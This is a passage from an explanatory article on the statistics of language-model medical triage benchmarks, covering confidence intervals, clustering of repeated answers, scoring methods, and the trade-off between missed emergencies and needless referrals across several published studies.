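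The one miss also depends on a doubtful label. The patient had white discharge with itching and a burning sensation. These symptoms usually suggest a minor infection, but the dataset labels the case critical, and the model rated it medium. If the label is wrong, the model recognised all 12 of the remaining critical patients, and its observed miss rate falls from 7.7% to zero. The upper limit of the exact interval would still be 26.5%, so readers would still know very little about how often the model misses emergencies.

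### Comparing models that all score 100%

McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two models that answered the same cases. It uses only the cases where one model was right and the other wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these cases is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

Zhou and Li report the disagreements behind each comparison. On their 300 questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right and GPT-4o-mini wrong 55 times, and the reverse happened 25 times. A split that uneven would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.001). Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed slightly more often (86 times), but chance could easily explain their split of 38 to 48 (p = 0.33).

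In the first IyawoBench test, no two models differed in whether their answers to the same case were safe. McNemar's test uses only the cases where two models differ, so it cannot rank these models by safety. A Bayesian comparison with the same prior for each model cannot rank them either, because each model still has a 50% chance of being the safer one, as it did before testing. Gabriel and colleagues used McNemar's test only for accuracy, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Llama 4 Scout by 8 points (p = 0.041). That result doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is safer, since accuracy also counts over-triage as an error.

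A difference of a few failures is not enough to separate two models. If one model has a perfect score and the other has five failures, all five disagreements favor the first model, and the p-value is 2 × 0.5^5 = 0.063. With six failures, it falls to 0.031. On a 100-case test, a perfect score is therefore not significantly different from a score of 95% at the usual 5% level.

If two models agree on all 100 cases, the exact method applies to their disagreements as it does to failures, and gives an upper limit of 3.6% on how often they would disagree on similar cases. The gap between their true safety rates can't be larger than their rate of disagreement, so the two may be close enough for a clinic choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one.

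The strict score breaks some of the ties. In the second IyawoBench test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23%, with a Wilson interval of 15.8% to 32.2%. It disagrees with each of the other two models on 77 cases, all in the same direction, which chance could not plausibly produce. The other two models remain tied. Running more cases of the same kind would narrow the intervals, but it might take thousands to produce six disagreements between those two models. Harder emergencies, such as illnesses that are still developing, would probably separate them sooner.

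## Repeated answers to the same cases

The confidence intervals for IyawoBench treat each answer as a separate test. That is reasonable when a model answers each vignette once and the vignettes really differ. But many studies give a model the same vignette ten or twenty times, or change one detail and ask again. If a model always gives the same answer to a vignette, asking 200 times reveals no more than asking once, so a thousand answers to five such vignettes amount to only five tests.

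Answers that share a vignette, a scenario or a model are clustered data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* gives the example of a reading test with several questions about one passage. These questions provide less information than the same number about different passages, so the usual standard error formula makes the score look more precise than it is.

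### How much a repeated answer is worth

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between two answers from the same cluster. At 0, one answer to a vignette gives no clue to the next. At 1, every answer to a given vignette is the same. For n answers in clusters of m,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The denominator is called the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to Kish's work on survey sampling. The table shows the formula's results for 160 answers, 16 for each of 10 vignettes.

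| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 14.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 16 | 10 |

Even a weak correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between repeated answers removes more than half of the apparent sample. Extra reruns soon add little, because the effective sample size for a single case cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times. For the most consistent model, the ten ratings were equivalent to 1.12 independent ones, and by the paper's estimate another ten would have added less than 0.01. For the least consistent model, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.8.

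### What 64 and 128 answers can support

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%). These answers cover only two scenarios, asthma (28 of 32 under-triaged) and diabetic ketoacidosis (5 of 32). If the answers were independent, the exact 95% interval would be 39% to 64%. Clustering them by scenario gives an intracluster correlation (ρ) of about 0.67, a design effect of 21.8 and an effective sample size of 2.9.

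Two scenarios are too few to estimate even ρ with any confidence. A simpler calculation treats the two scenario rates, 87.5% and 15.6%, as two observations. The standard formula then gives their average a margin of error of 457 percentage points either way, so the interval covers every possible rate. The interval from 39% to 64% estimates only how often ChatGPT Health would under-triage these same two patients if the researchers repeated the test.

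The result for the four textbook emergencies, no errors in 128 answers, should be interpreted with the same care, because the upper limit on the failure rate depends on the question being asked.

| Question about ChatGPT Health in January 2026 | Independent units | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often would it fail on these same four scenarios? | 128 answers | 2.3% |
| How often would it fail on the stroke scenario? | 32 answers | 8.9% |
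| What share of textbook emergencies would it get wrong? | 4 scenarios | 53% |

The first two limits assume that answers to a fixed scenario vary independently. The third assumes that 32 answers are enough to show whether the model fails on a scenario. It also assumes that the four scenarios are a random sample of textbook emergencies, although the researchers chose them themselves. The 53% is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

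One of the study's reviewers had made the same point about its 960 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed, replying that the number reflected the study's design "rather than 960 independent clinical scenarios".

The researchers' analysis of the model's confidence shows how treating repeated answers to the same vignette as independent can mislead. ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. If the answers were independent, chance could hardly explain that gap. But when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette, they found no clear relationship between confidence and correctness (p = 0.47). The model seems to have reported higher confidence on easier vignettes, which doesn't help a user judge whether a particular answer is right.

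### A clustered interval, step by step

In Weilnhammer and colleagues' psychiatric benchmark, the 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The published 95% interval, which allows for clustering, is 1.8% to 15.9%. Treating the answers as independent would give a narrower interval of about 3.5% to 8%.

The interval is so wide because the errors were concentrated in a few places. Two of the 28 emergency vignettes account for 12 of the 23 errors, and two of the 15 chatbots account for 14. The researchers therefore clustered the answers both by chatbot and by case group, meaning a combination of a psychiatric condition and a type of risk. Each case group has one emergency vignette. The published counts are enough to reproduce the interval:

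1. Score each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, then subtract the overall rate of 0.055.
2. Add up the results within each case group and square the total. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed an emergency involving severe panic, which gives 7 − 15 × 0.055 = 6.2, or 38 when squared. Evenly spread errors would keep these totals close to zero. The squares for all 28 groups add up to 74.
3. Do the same for each chatbot. Qwen3-235B missed 8 of 28 emergencies and contributes 42 of the total of 80.
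4. Square the result for each single answer and add those up too, which gives 22. This is the figure that an analysis assuming independence would use.
5. Add the totals from steps 2 and 3 and subtract the one from step 4, which both of them include. With small corrections for the number of clusters, the result is 140.
6. Divide 140 by 22 to get a design effect of about 6.5. The 415 answers are worth about 64 independent ones, and the standard error is about 2.5 times as large as under independence.
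7. Calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. Use a multiplier of 2.14 instead of the usual 1.96, because there are only 15 chatbots.

How to cluster the answers depends on the question. A reader interested in chatbots in general needs to cluster by both vignette and chatbot. Someone choosing a single chatbot can use an ordinary exact confidence interval on its 28 answers if the vignettes are independent, because each emergency vignette appears only once.

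Even the wider interval may be a little too narrow. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for this method and warns that, with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. The larger multiplier in the last step corrects for only part of this.

### When no case has failed

Like the Wald interval, this method gives a perfect score an interval of zero width.

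The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers a bootstrap for clustered data that draws whole clusters at random instead of single answers. This is the right approach when there are many clusters and some of them contain failures. The four textbook emergencies had no failures, so the interval would still run from 0% to 0%. The asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios are two clusters, so the new samples could only have error rates of 15.6%, 51.6% or 87.5%.

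Evaluators also can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because the results don't vary between or within clusters. They can instead count each scenario as one observation and use the exact method, as in the 53% limit above, or use an estimate of ρ from another model that failed on some of the same cases. If they use another model's ρ, they should explain why the two models' errors would be similarly clustered.

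A third option is a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. Bowyer and colleagues tested this on simulated data. In small samples, intervals based on ordinary or clustered standard errors missed the true rate too often, while the Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as they should. The simulation favoured the Bayesian method, though, because the researchers generated the data from the model that the method assumes.

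### Reruns, rewordings and new cases

A score can change because the model answers the same prompt differently, because someone words the same case differently, or because the test uses different cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from reruns from the noise due to the choice of questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also treats the wording of the prompt as a separate source. For a test with k cases, w wordings of each case and r runs of each wording, the variance of the average score is roughly

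V(cases) / k + V(wordings) / (k × w) + V(reruns) / (k × w × r)

More reruns shrink only the last term, while more cases shrink all three.

In the psychiatric benchmark, Weilnhammer and colleagues collected three answers to each of 1,400 messages, and all three agreed 91.1% of the time. To test the effect of wording, they had a different language model write the patients' messages from the same vignettes, and average accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Individual answers may have changed more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The choice of case made a much bigger difference. The chatbots' 23 errors on emergencies all came from nine of the 28 emergency vignettes.

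Wording can matter more in other tests. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions on general knowledge, science and mathematics with typos, stray spaces and paraphrases that kept the meaning. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of that variance may be chance differences between runs. The ChatGPT Health study also ran each version only once. The model gave the right answer to 3 of the 16 versions of the asthma vignette with objective data, but the study can't show whether a changed detail or chance was responsible.

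Reruns are more useful for comparing models. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, noise from reruns is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. On a test of 164 coding problems, averaging over reruns reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Triage evaluators may gain less from averaging if their models' answers are as stable as those in the psychiatric benchmark.

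### Averages, majority votes and worst-of-k

Evaluators who collect several answers to each case must decide how to combine them. An average gives the share of all answers that were wrong. A majority vote keeps only the most common answer to each case. A worst-of-k score counts a case as failed if any of its k answers was wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues' counts for the four original ChatGPT Health emergency vignettes show how much the score depends on the method.

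| | Average | Majority of 16 | Worst of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with objective data | 13 of 16 wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ketoacidosis, with objective data | 5 of 16 wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 wrong | Right | Right |
| Under-triage rate | 51.6% | 50% | 75% |

A patient usually asks once and acts on the answer, so the average across repeated answers is the best estimate of that patient's risk. Under a majority vote, the ketoacidosis case with objective data counts as a success, although nearly a third of the answers advised waiting.

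Taking a majority vote over repeated answers lowers the measured error rate on cases a model usually gets right and raises it on cases the model usually gets wrong. If a model misses a case 10% of the time, the majority of three answers will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If it misses the case 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong 64.8% of the time. The vote is a fair measure of a product that queries the model several times and shows the most common answer, but not of an ordinary chatbot. AcuityBench used the most common of five answers, so its under-triage rates may differ from what a person asking once would experience. The difference may be small, since a majority vote over three answers in the psychiatric benchmark raised emergency sensitivity only from 94.3% to 94.9%.

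Worst-of-k estimates the chance that at least one of k people with the same problem gets bad advice. If a model misses a case 10% of the time, the score is 27.1% with three answers and 81.5% with 16, so it means little unless the study reports k. Worst-of-k is useful for finding cases that a model handles unreliably. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on OpenAI's HealthBench drops by a third, even though leading models' average scores had doubled within a year.

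### More repeatable, but no safer

Developers can make a model's answers vary less between runs by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of 0, a model usually gives nearly the same answer each time. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested whether lowering the temperature also made the advice safer. The audit gave Japanese symptom vignettes to gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, which had to choose one of ten actions, from resting at home to calling an ambulance.

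For urgent cases, Harada measured how often repeated answers matched the most common one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised this agreement from 0.44 to 0.91 with one prompt and from 0.46 to 0.93 with another. Under-triage stayed at 100% with the first prompt and rose from 99.7% to 100% with the second. The answers varied more at a temperature of 1, but almost all of them recommended actions that were not urgent enough. At a temperature of 0, the most common advice for both a sudden severe headache and a swollen face with throat discomfort was self-care.

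The 1,422 answers to urgent cases came from only six scenarios, which Harada had combined with different patient profiles. If the six were a random sample, failing all of them would show, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the model fails on at least 61% of similar scenarios. That is still a poor result, but it is much less certain than it would be if the 1,422 answers were independent.

The prompt may also explain part of the failure. It told the model to act as a layperson instead of a clinician, and the list of actions included asking family and searching online. The answers may therefore reflect what a layperson would do rather than the model's best advice. The comparison between temperatures is still informative because the instruction was the same at both.

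### Near-copies from one template

Vignettes can be clustered even if a model answers each only once. A program that fills in a template with different ages and temperatures may produce a hundred nearly identical cases. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, measured this clustering in questions generated from shared rules, about 45 per rule. The average ρ across 30 models was 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40. Accounting for the clustering widened the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

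Medical vignettes may vary more than that, but IyawoBench's 100 critical cases come from one program and cover only five illnesses. If ρ within an illness were just 0.1, the design effect for an average of 20 cases per illness would be 2.9, and the 100 cases would give about as much information as 34 independent ones. The exact lower confidence limit for a perfect score would then fall from 96.4% to about 90%. Checking whether Llama 3.1 8B's 77 downgrades were concentrated in particular illnesses would be one way to estimate ρ.

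Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to avoid generating near-duplicate vignettes. Their prompt asked for "an independent case, not a trivial edit of a prior one", and a second call to the model checked each vignette for signs of a template. However, a model can follow such instructions and still reuse the same few storylines. Evaluators can check for this by reading the critical cases side by side and grouping those that a doctor would recognise as the same patient with different numbers.

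## Why a safe model can be inaccurate, and an accurate one unsafe

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated all 100 emergencies in the second IyawoBench test "refer now", but it gave the correct level for only 63% of the 200 cases. This is possible because the strict safety score uses only the critical cases, while accuracy also counts needless referrals as errors.

### How far apart the two scores can be

Suppose that a share π of the cases is critical and that the model's strict score is S. Correct answers to critical cases then make up πS of all cases. The model may get none of the other cases right, or all of them, so

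πS ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − π(1 − S)

If 1% of cases are emergencies, a model that labels every case as routine is 99% accurate but misses every emergency. A model that labels every case as an emergency catches them all, but is only 1% accurate.

The limits are tighter in IyawoBench, where half the cases are emergencies. Accuracy also limits the strict score, which can't be higher than accuracy divided by π. In the first version, Llama 3.1 8B gave 78 correct answers. Even if all 78 were for emergencies, at least 22 of the 100 emergency patients did not get "refer now". Llama 3.3 70B gave 86 correct answers, so at least 14 did not get it from that model. Both models had a published safety score of 100%, which rules out "treat here", so these patients must have got "refer today" or an unreadable reply. The accuracy figures that Gabriel and colleagues published in May therefore already gave reason to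 doubt two of the perfect safety scores.

In July, with a longer reply limit and a program that could read more answer formats, Llama 3.3 70B kept all 100 emergencies at "refer now". Some of its earlier failures may have been replies that the earlier program could not read.

### Programs that give everyone the same answer

A program that gives every patient the same answer is a useful baseline. On IyawoBench, always answering "refer now" gives a strict score of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. That is more accurate than two of the four models with readable replies in the first version (Llama 3.3 70B at 43% and Llama 3.1 8B at 39%) and one of the three in the second (Llama 3.1 8B at 46%).

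The program does this well only because half the cases are emergencies. The next table shows accuracy recalculated for an invented clinic where 1% of patients need "refer now", 9% need "refer today" and 90% need "treat here". The calculation assumes that each model is right as often at each level as it was in Gabriel and Olawuyi's test.

| | Strict safety score | Accuracy, IyawoBench mix | Accuracy, invented clinic |
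|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 63% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 68% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 46% | 90% |
| Always "refer now" | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| Always "treat here" | 0% | 20% | 90% |

Llama 3.1 8B goes from the least accurate of the three models to the most accurate, but it still downgrades 77% of emergencies. As the last row shows, its 90% accuracy is no better than that of sending nobody to hospital.

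Some benchmarks score models against a program that gives every patient the same answer. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), by the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, tested 20 models on 900 synthetic patients of a family doctor. The models had to decide whether each patient needed more than routine care. A perfect model scores 100, and a program that escalates every patient as a suspected heart attack scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, mainly because it missed 49.4% of the serious cases. The scores depend on how heavily the company penalises each kind of error, but a negative score is an easily understood warning that a model did worse than the program.

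A program that always gives the same answer can look better or worse than a model depending on whether evaluators count severe errors or the cases that contain them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested the treatment advice of 31 models on 100 real cases that family doctors had sent to specialists. A program that offered only reassurance made 29 severely harmful errors, fewer than the roughly 40 made by o4 mini and GPT-4o mini. But it made at least one such error in about 29% of cases, compared with about 22% for the worst model. The two measures disagree because the weakest models made several severe errors in some cases, while the program's errors were spread out.

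### Telling cases apart and choosing a cut point

A model's triage errors depend on how well it distinguishes critical cases from others and on its cut point, the level of suspicion at which it moves from one disposition to the next. A two-level example shows how much the cut point alone matters.

A hypothetical model gives every patient a suspicion score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the mean is 0 for non-critical patients and 2 for critical patients. One patient in ten is critical, and the model sends everyone who scores above a cut point to hospital.

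The most accurate cut point is the score at which a patient is equally likely to be critical or non-critical. Non-critical patients are nine times as common, so at that score the curve for critical patients is nine times as high as the curve for non-critical patients. At a score of x, it is e^(2x − 2) times as high, which equals 9 when x = 1 + ln(9)/2, or about 2.10. The table compares that cut point with three lower ones, for 1,000 patients.

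| Cut point | Critical patients missed, of 100 | Others sent to hospital, of 900 | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 54 | 16 | 46% | 93% |
| 1.00 | 16 | 143 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.36 | 5 | 325 | 95% | 67% |
| −0.33 | 1 | 565 | 99% | 43% |

All four rows describe the same model. Whatever the cut point, it gives a randomly chosen critical patient a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen non-critical patient 92% of the time. A developer who tuned this model for accuracy would choose the first row, where it misses more than half of the emergencies. Even then, the model would be only three percentage points more accurate than a program that sent nobody to hospital.

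Greater ability reduces both kinds of error. If the two curves were three standard deviations apart instead of two, a model with its cut point set for 99% sensitivity would send 225 non-critical patients to hospital instead of 565, and its accuracy would be 77%. So a model with a high safety score and low accuracy may have poor ability, a low cut point, or both, and the two scores alone cannot show which.

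### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

Chatbots don't usually report a suspicion score, so researchers have to infer the cut points from the answers. Weilnhammer and colleagues did this in their study of psychiatric emergencies. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as psychosis with a risk of violence. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote one vignette at each of four levels:

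- A: self-care or an appointment that the patient already has
- B: an assessment within a week
- C: an assessment within 24 to 48 hours
- D: emergency care now

One of the psychiatrists checked all 112 vignettes. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned them into messages of about 560 words, written as if by the patient or someone who knew the patient. The messages included every fact needed to choose a level, so the chatbots didn't have to ask questions. The researchers collected nearly all the answers in late March 2026.

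The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, always to level C, so all 15 would have a perfect lenient score. Their accuracy was much lower, ranging from 42.0% for GPT-4o to 71.8% for Grok-4. They were right on 94.4% of D cases, 52.4% of C cases, 19.6% of B cases and 46.2% of A cases, and four of them got every B case wrong. In 763 of the 786 errors (97.1%), the chatbot chose a level that was too urgent.

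| | Accuracy | Emergencies missed | C cases given D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 71.8% | 1 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 1 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5% | 2 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 0 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.8% | 6 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 0 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.1% | 8 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 0 of 28 | 21 of 28 |

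DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B each got 55 of the 112 cases right, but Qwen3-235B missed eight emergencies and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed none. An eight-to-zero split is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). On the C and D cases, Llama 4 Maverick made eight errors and Claude Sonnet 4 made nine. Six of Llama's errors were missed emergencies, while seven of Claude's were false alarms, which is the pattern different cut points would produce.

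Among all 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The seven that missed none were all less than 58% accurate, and the five most accurate each missed at least one. However, one or two misses in 28 are too few to distinguish a chatbot from one that missed none.

A newer version of a model can also be much more accurate without being safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with almost all of the gain coming from A and B cases. But it missed one emergency, while the older model missed none.

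### Were the chatbots' cut points to blame?

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested in three ways whether the chatbots differed in ability or only in their cut points. They first measured how well each chatbot ranked the cases by urgency, using a rank correlation that is 0 for no relationship and close to 1 for a nearly perfect order. The chatbots scored between 0.785 and 0.867, a narrow range compared with that of their accuracy. These scores had no clear relation to accuracy.

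They then fitted a statistical model in which chatbots place patients on a single scale of urgency and divide it with three cut points. The model fitted the answers much better when each chatbot had its own cut points. Also letting the chatbots differ in ability did not clearly improve the fit (p = 0.59).

Finally, the researchers tried to correct the cut points by relabelling the answers. For example, if a chatbot often answers C when the correct level is B, its C can be read as B. They worked out the best relabelling rules for each chatbot from one set of messages, then applied them unchanged to its answers to a second set that GPT-5.4 had written about the same patients. For the 13 chatbots still available, average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none missed more emergencies than before.

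These results are good evidence that cut points explain most of the differences in accuracy. But both sets of messages described the same 112 patients, so the rules might work less well on new patients. Relabelling also can't separate patients who got the same letter, and GPT-5.4 answered D for all 28 emergencies and 21 of the C cases. The chatbots' confidence ratings would not help much either, because 95.6% of them were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

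The missed emergencies are harder to explain by cut points alone. In most of them, the chatbot described a severe decline or a patient who could not stay safe, then chose C, often because the patient had no suicide plan and was not violent. One patient was a single parent too depressed to feed or supervise three young children. If a chatbot ranks patients like this below suicidal patients who are no more urgent, it has put them in the wrong order. With a lower cut point, the chatbot would catch them but would also send many less urgent patients to hospital.

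The researchers' labels also affect how cautious the chatbots appear. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes independently, and at least three-quarters of the raters agreed on a level for 62 of them. When the clinicians' label for one of these 62 differed from the researchers', it was usually more urgent. Using the clinicians' labels lowers over-triage on these vignettes from 36.1% to 23.1%, and about 85% of the remaining errors are too urgent. Emergency under-triage is 8.1% by the clinicians' labels, compared with 5.5% by the researchers'. The chatbots were still too cautious overall, but less so than the 97.1% figure suggests. Most of the clinicians' specialties are unknown, and only one is recorded as a psychiatrist, so their labels are not clearly better than the researchers'.

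### Three error patterns in IyawoBench

The rates published for the second IyawoBench test are enough to rebuild most of each model's table of answers. They give only the total number of referrals for the "treat here" cases, so the table below does not split those referrals into "refer now" and "refer today".

| Correct level | Model's answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
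| Refer now (100) | Refer now | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| | Refer today | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| | Treat here | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer today (60) | Refer now | 51 | 34 | 0 |
| | Refer today | 5 | 5 | 31 |
| | Treat here | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| Treat here (40) | Either referral | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| | Treat here | 21 | 31 | 38 |

The correct answers add up to 126, 136 and 92, which match the published accuracies of 63%, 68% and 46%.

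Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors overstate urgency. Llama 3.3 70B rarely classifies patients at the middle level, same-day care, correctly. It sends most of them to hospital immediately and about a third home. Llama 3.1 8B tends to understate urgency at both upper levels.

Llama 3.1 8B's errors look like a problem with its cut point, because it never gave an emergency patient the lowest level and never gave a same-day patient the highest. If a clinic's software displayed "refer now" whenever the model answered "refer today", all 100 emergencies would get "refer now", along with 31 of the 60 same-day patients and 2 of the 40 who could stay at the clinic. The strict score would rise from 23% to 100%, and accuracy would rise from 46% to 69%, slightly above the accuracy of either of the other models.

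That calculation uses the same answers to choose and test the rule, so a clinic would need to try the rule on new cases. The rule also leaves 29 same-day patients at "treat here", more than with Llama 3.3 70B. Still, the small model seems to tell these cases apart about as well as Llama 3.3 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters, and the strict score of 23% does not show this.

### When the more accurate model misses more

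Other tests show similar reversals between models. In the AcuityBench test from April 2026 that required models to answer with a letter, GPT-5-mini was right on 78.0% of the clear cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 63.0%. But GPT-5-mini under-triaged 16.5% of the cases, about twice as many as Claude Haiku 4.5 (8.2%). Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate because it over-triaged 28.8%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5-mini. When the models answered in conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had both the higher accuracy and the lower under-triage rate, so such a reversal can depend on the answer format.

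Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy does not distinguish between clinically different failures. Some of them had already made this point in the title of another 2026 preprint, *Aggregate benchmark scores obscure patient safety implications of errors across frontier language models*.

A model can do well on both accuracy and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest accuracy of the 12 models (79.3%) and the lowest under-triage rate (2.5%), and it recognised 260 of 262 emergencies. It also over-triaged less than Gemini 2.5 Flash. A different cut point can't explain fewer errors in both directions, so Pro is probably better than Flash at telling cases apart.

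In Zhou and Li's test on 300 patient questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave about 30 more correct answers than GPT-4o-mini, but it recognised only 11 of the 26 emergencies, while GPT-4o-mini recognised 16. Of the 63 patients who needed emergency care or a doctor's review within 48 hours, GPT-4o-mini assigned 62 to one of the two most urgent levels, and Llama 3.1 8B assigned 55.

GPT-4o-mini also had the lowest under-triage rate of any system in the test (5.3%), but it recognised 16 of the 26 emergencies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 17. Even a simple classifier based on word counts recognised 17, but it rated seven of the other nine at least two levels too low, an error that Claude Haiku 4.5 never made.

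OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches the medical literature, is an even closer match on accuracy. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it the same 960 prompts that Ramaswamy and colleagues had used for ChatGPT Health.

| Cases with a single correct level | OpenEvidence | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 320 of 480 (66.7%) | 318 of 480 (66.3%) |
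| Emergencies under-triaged | 12.5% | 51.6% |
| "Monitor at home" cases over-triaged | 68.0% | 64.8% |

OpenEvidence's published accuracy of 71.3% excludes 31 responses in which the tool did not recommend a triage level. If those responses are counted as wrong, OpenEvidence and ChatGPT Health are almost equally accurate, but ChatGPT Health missed about four times as many emergencies. OpenEvidence missed no emergencies when the prompt included objective data such as vital signs, but missed 25% of them when the prompt gave only symptoms.

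The difference in missed emergencies comes from just two patients, one with asthma and one with ketoacidosis, so it does not show that OpenEvidence is four times as safe in general. The refusals are also hard to classify. All were for patients who could stay at home or wait weeks for an appointment, and a doctor might not mind a tool declining to choose a triage level for them.

Accuracy can be misleading for current models too. In the October 2026 results from Cortico Health Technologies, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of serious cases and needlessly escalated 27.7% of benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, missed 15.0% but needlessly escalated only 16.9%. If one patient in ten had a serious condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 would make the right escalation decision in 83% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in only 75%. GPT-5.2 missed almost the same share of serious cases as Claude Opus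 5.5 (2.0%) but needlessly escalated 40.4% of benign ones, so its additional escalations did not catch more serious cases. These figures count an escalation as correct even if the model named the wrong danger. The cases are also synthetic, and the company left out many of the harder ones because it could not label them reliably.

### Recognising emergencies or escalating everyone

Gabriel and colleagues could not tell whether the perfect scores in the first version of IyawoBench came from recognising emergencies or from habitually escalating. Answers to non-emergency cases can distinguish these explanations, because a model that escalates regardless of the patient will answer "refer now" as often for people who don't need it as for people who do.

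The second version allows that comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave "refer now" to all 100 emergency patients and to between 51 and 70 of the 100 others. Llama 3.3 70B gave it to all 100 emergency patients and to between 34 and 43 of the others. Both models therefore distinguish emergencies from other cases to some extent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score on emergencies also reflects a strong tendency to escalate.

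The chatbots in the psychiatric study also did not escalate cases indiscriminately, and they rarely sent someone with a minor problem to an emergency department. Only 40 of their errors were off by two or more levels, so they gave D to at most 40 of the 839 A and B cases.

Comparisons like these are too easy if the non-emergencies look nothing like the emergencies. A model can learn to separate uncomplicated malaria from meningitis with convulsions by looking for a few alarming words. A harder test uses pairs of patients who differ only in the facts that decide the triage level. For example, one child has a fever, a stiff neck and drowsiness, while the other has the same fever but is alert and can move their neck freely. Clinicians agree beforehand that only the first child needs "refer now". The evaluators then count the pairs in which the model gives "refer now" to the first child and a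 less urgent level to the second. A program that always escalates gets a perfect strict score but separates none of the pairs.

The psychiatric vignettes come close to this design, because each emergency has a C case with the same condition and type of risk, though the two cases describe different people. The seven chatbots with perfect strict scores separated between 6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 14 (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the 28 pairs. These chatbots can tell a crisis from a routine problem, but each gives emergency advice to at least half of the patients who, by the researchers' labels, could wait a day or two.

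## Weighing missed emergencies against needless referrals

Clinics often have to choose between a model that misses fewer emergencies and one that refers fewer people needlessly. Some of these choices are easy. If evaluators plot each model's under-triage rate against its over-triage rate, they can drop any model that does worse than another on both. These are four of the AcuityBench models when they had to answer with a letter:

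| | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 28.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on both measures, which rules it out. The other three form what decision analysts call a Pareto front, where a model that does better on one measure does worse on the other. GPT-5-mini had the lowest over-triage rate of all 12 models that Linzmayer and colleagues tested, but it under-triaged more than six times as many cases as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing among the three requires deciding how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed emergency.

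### When escalation pays

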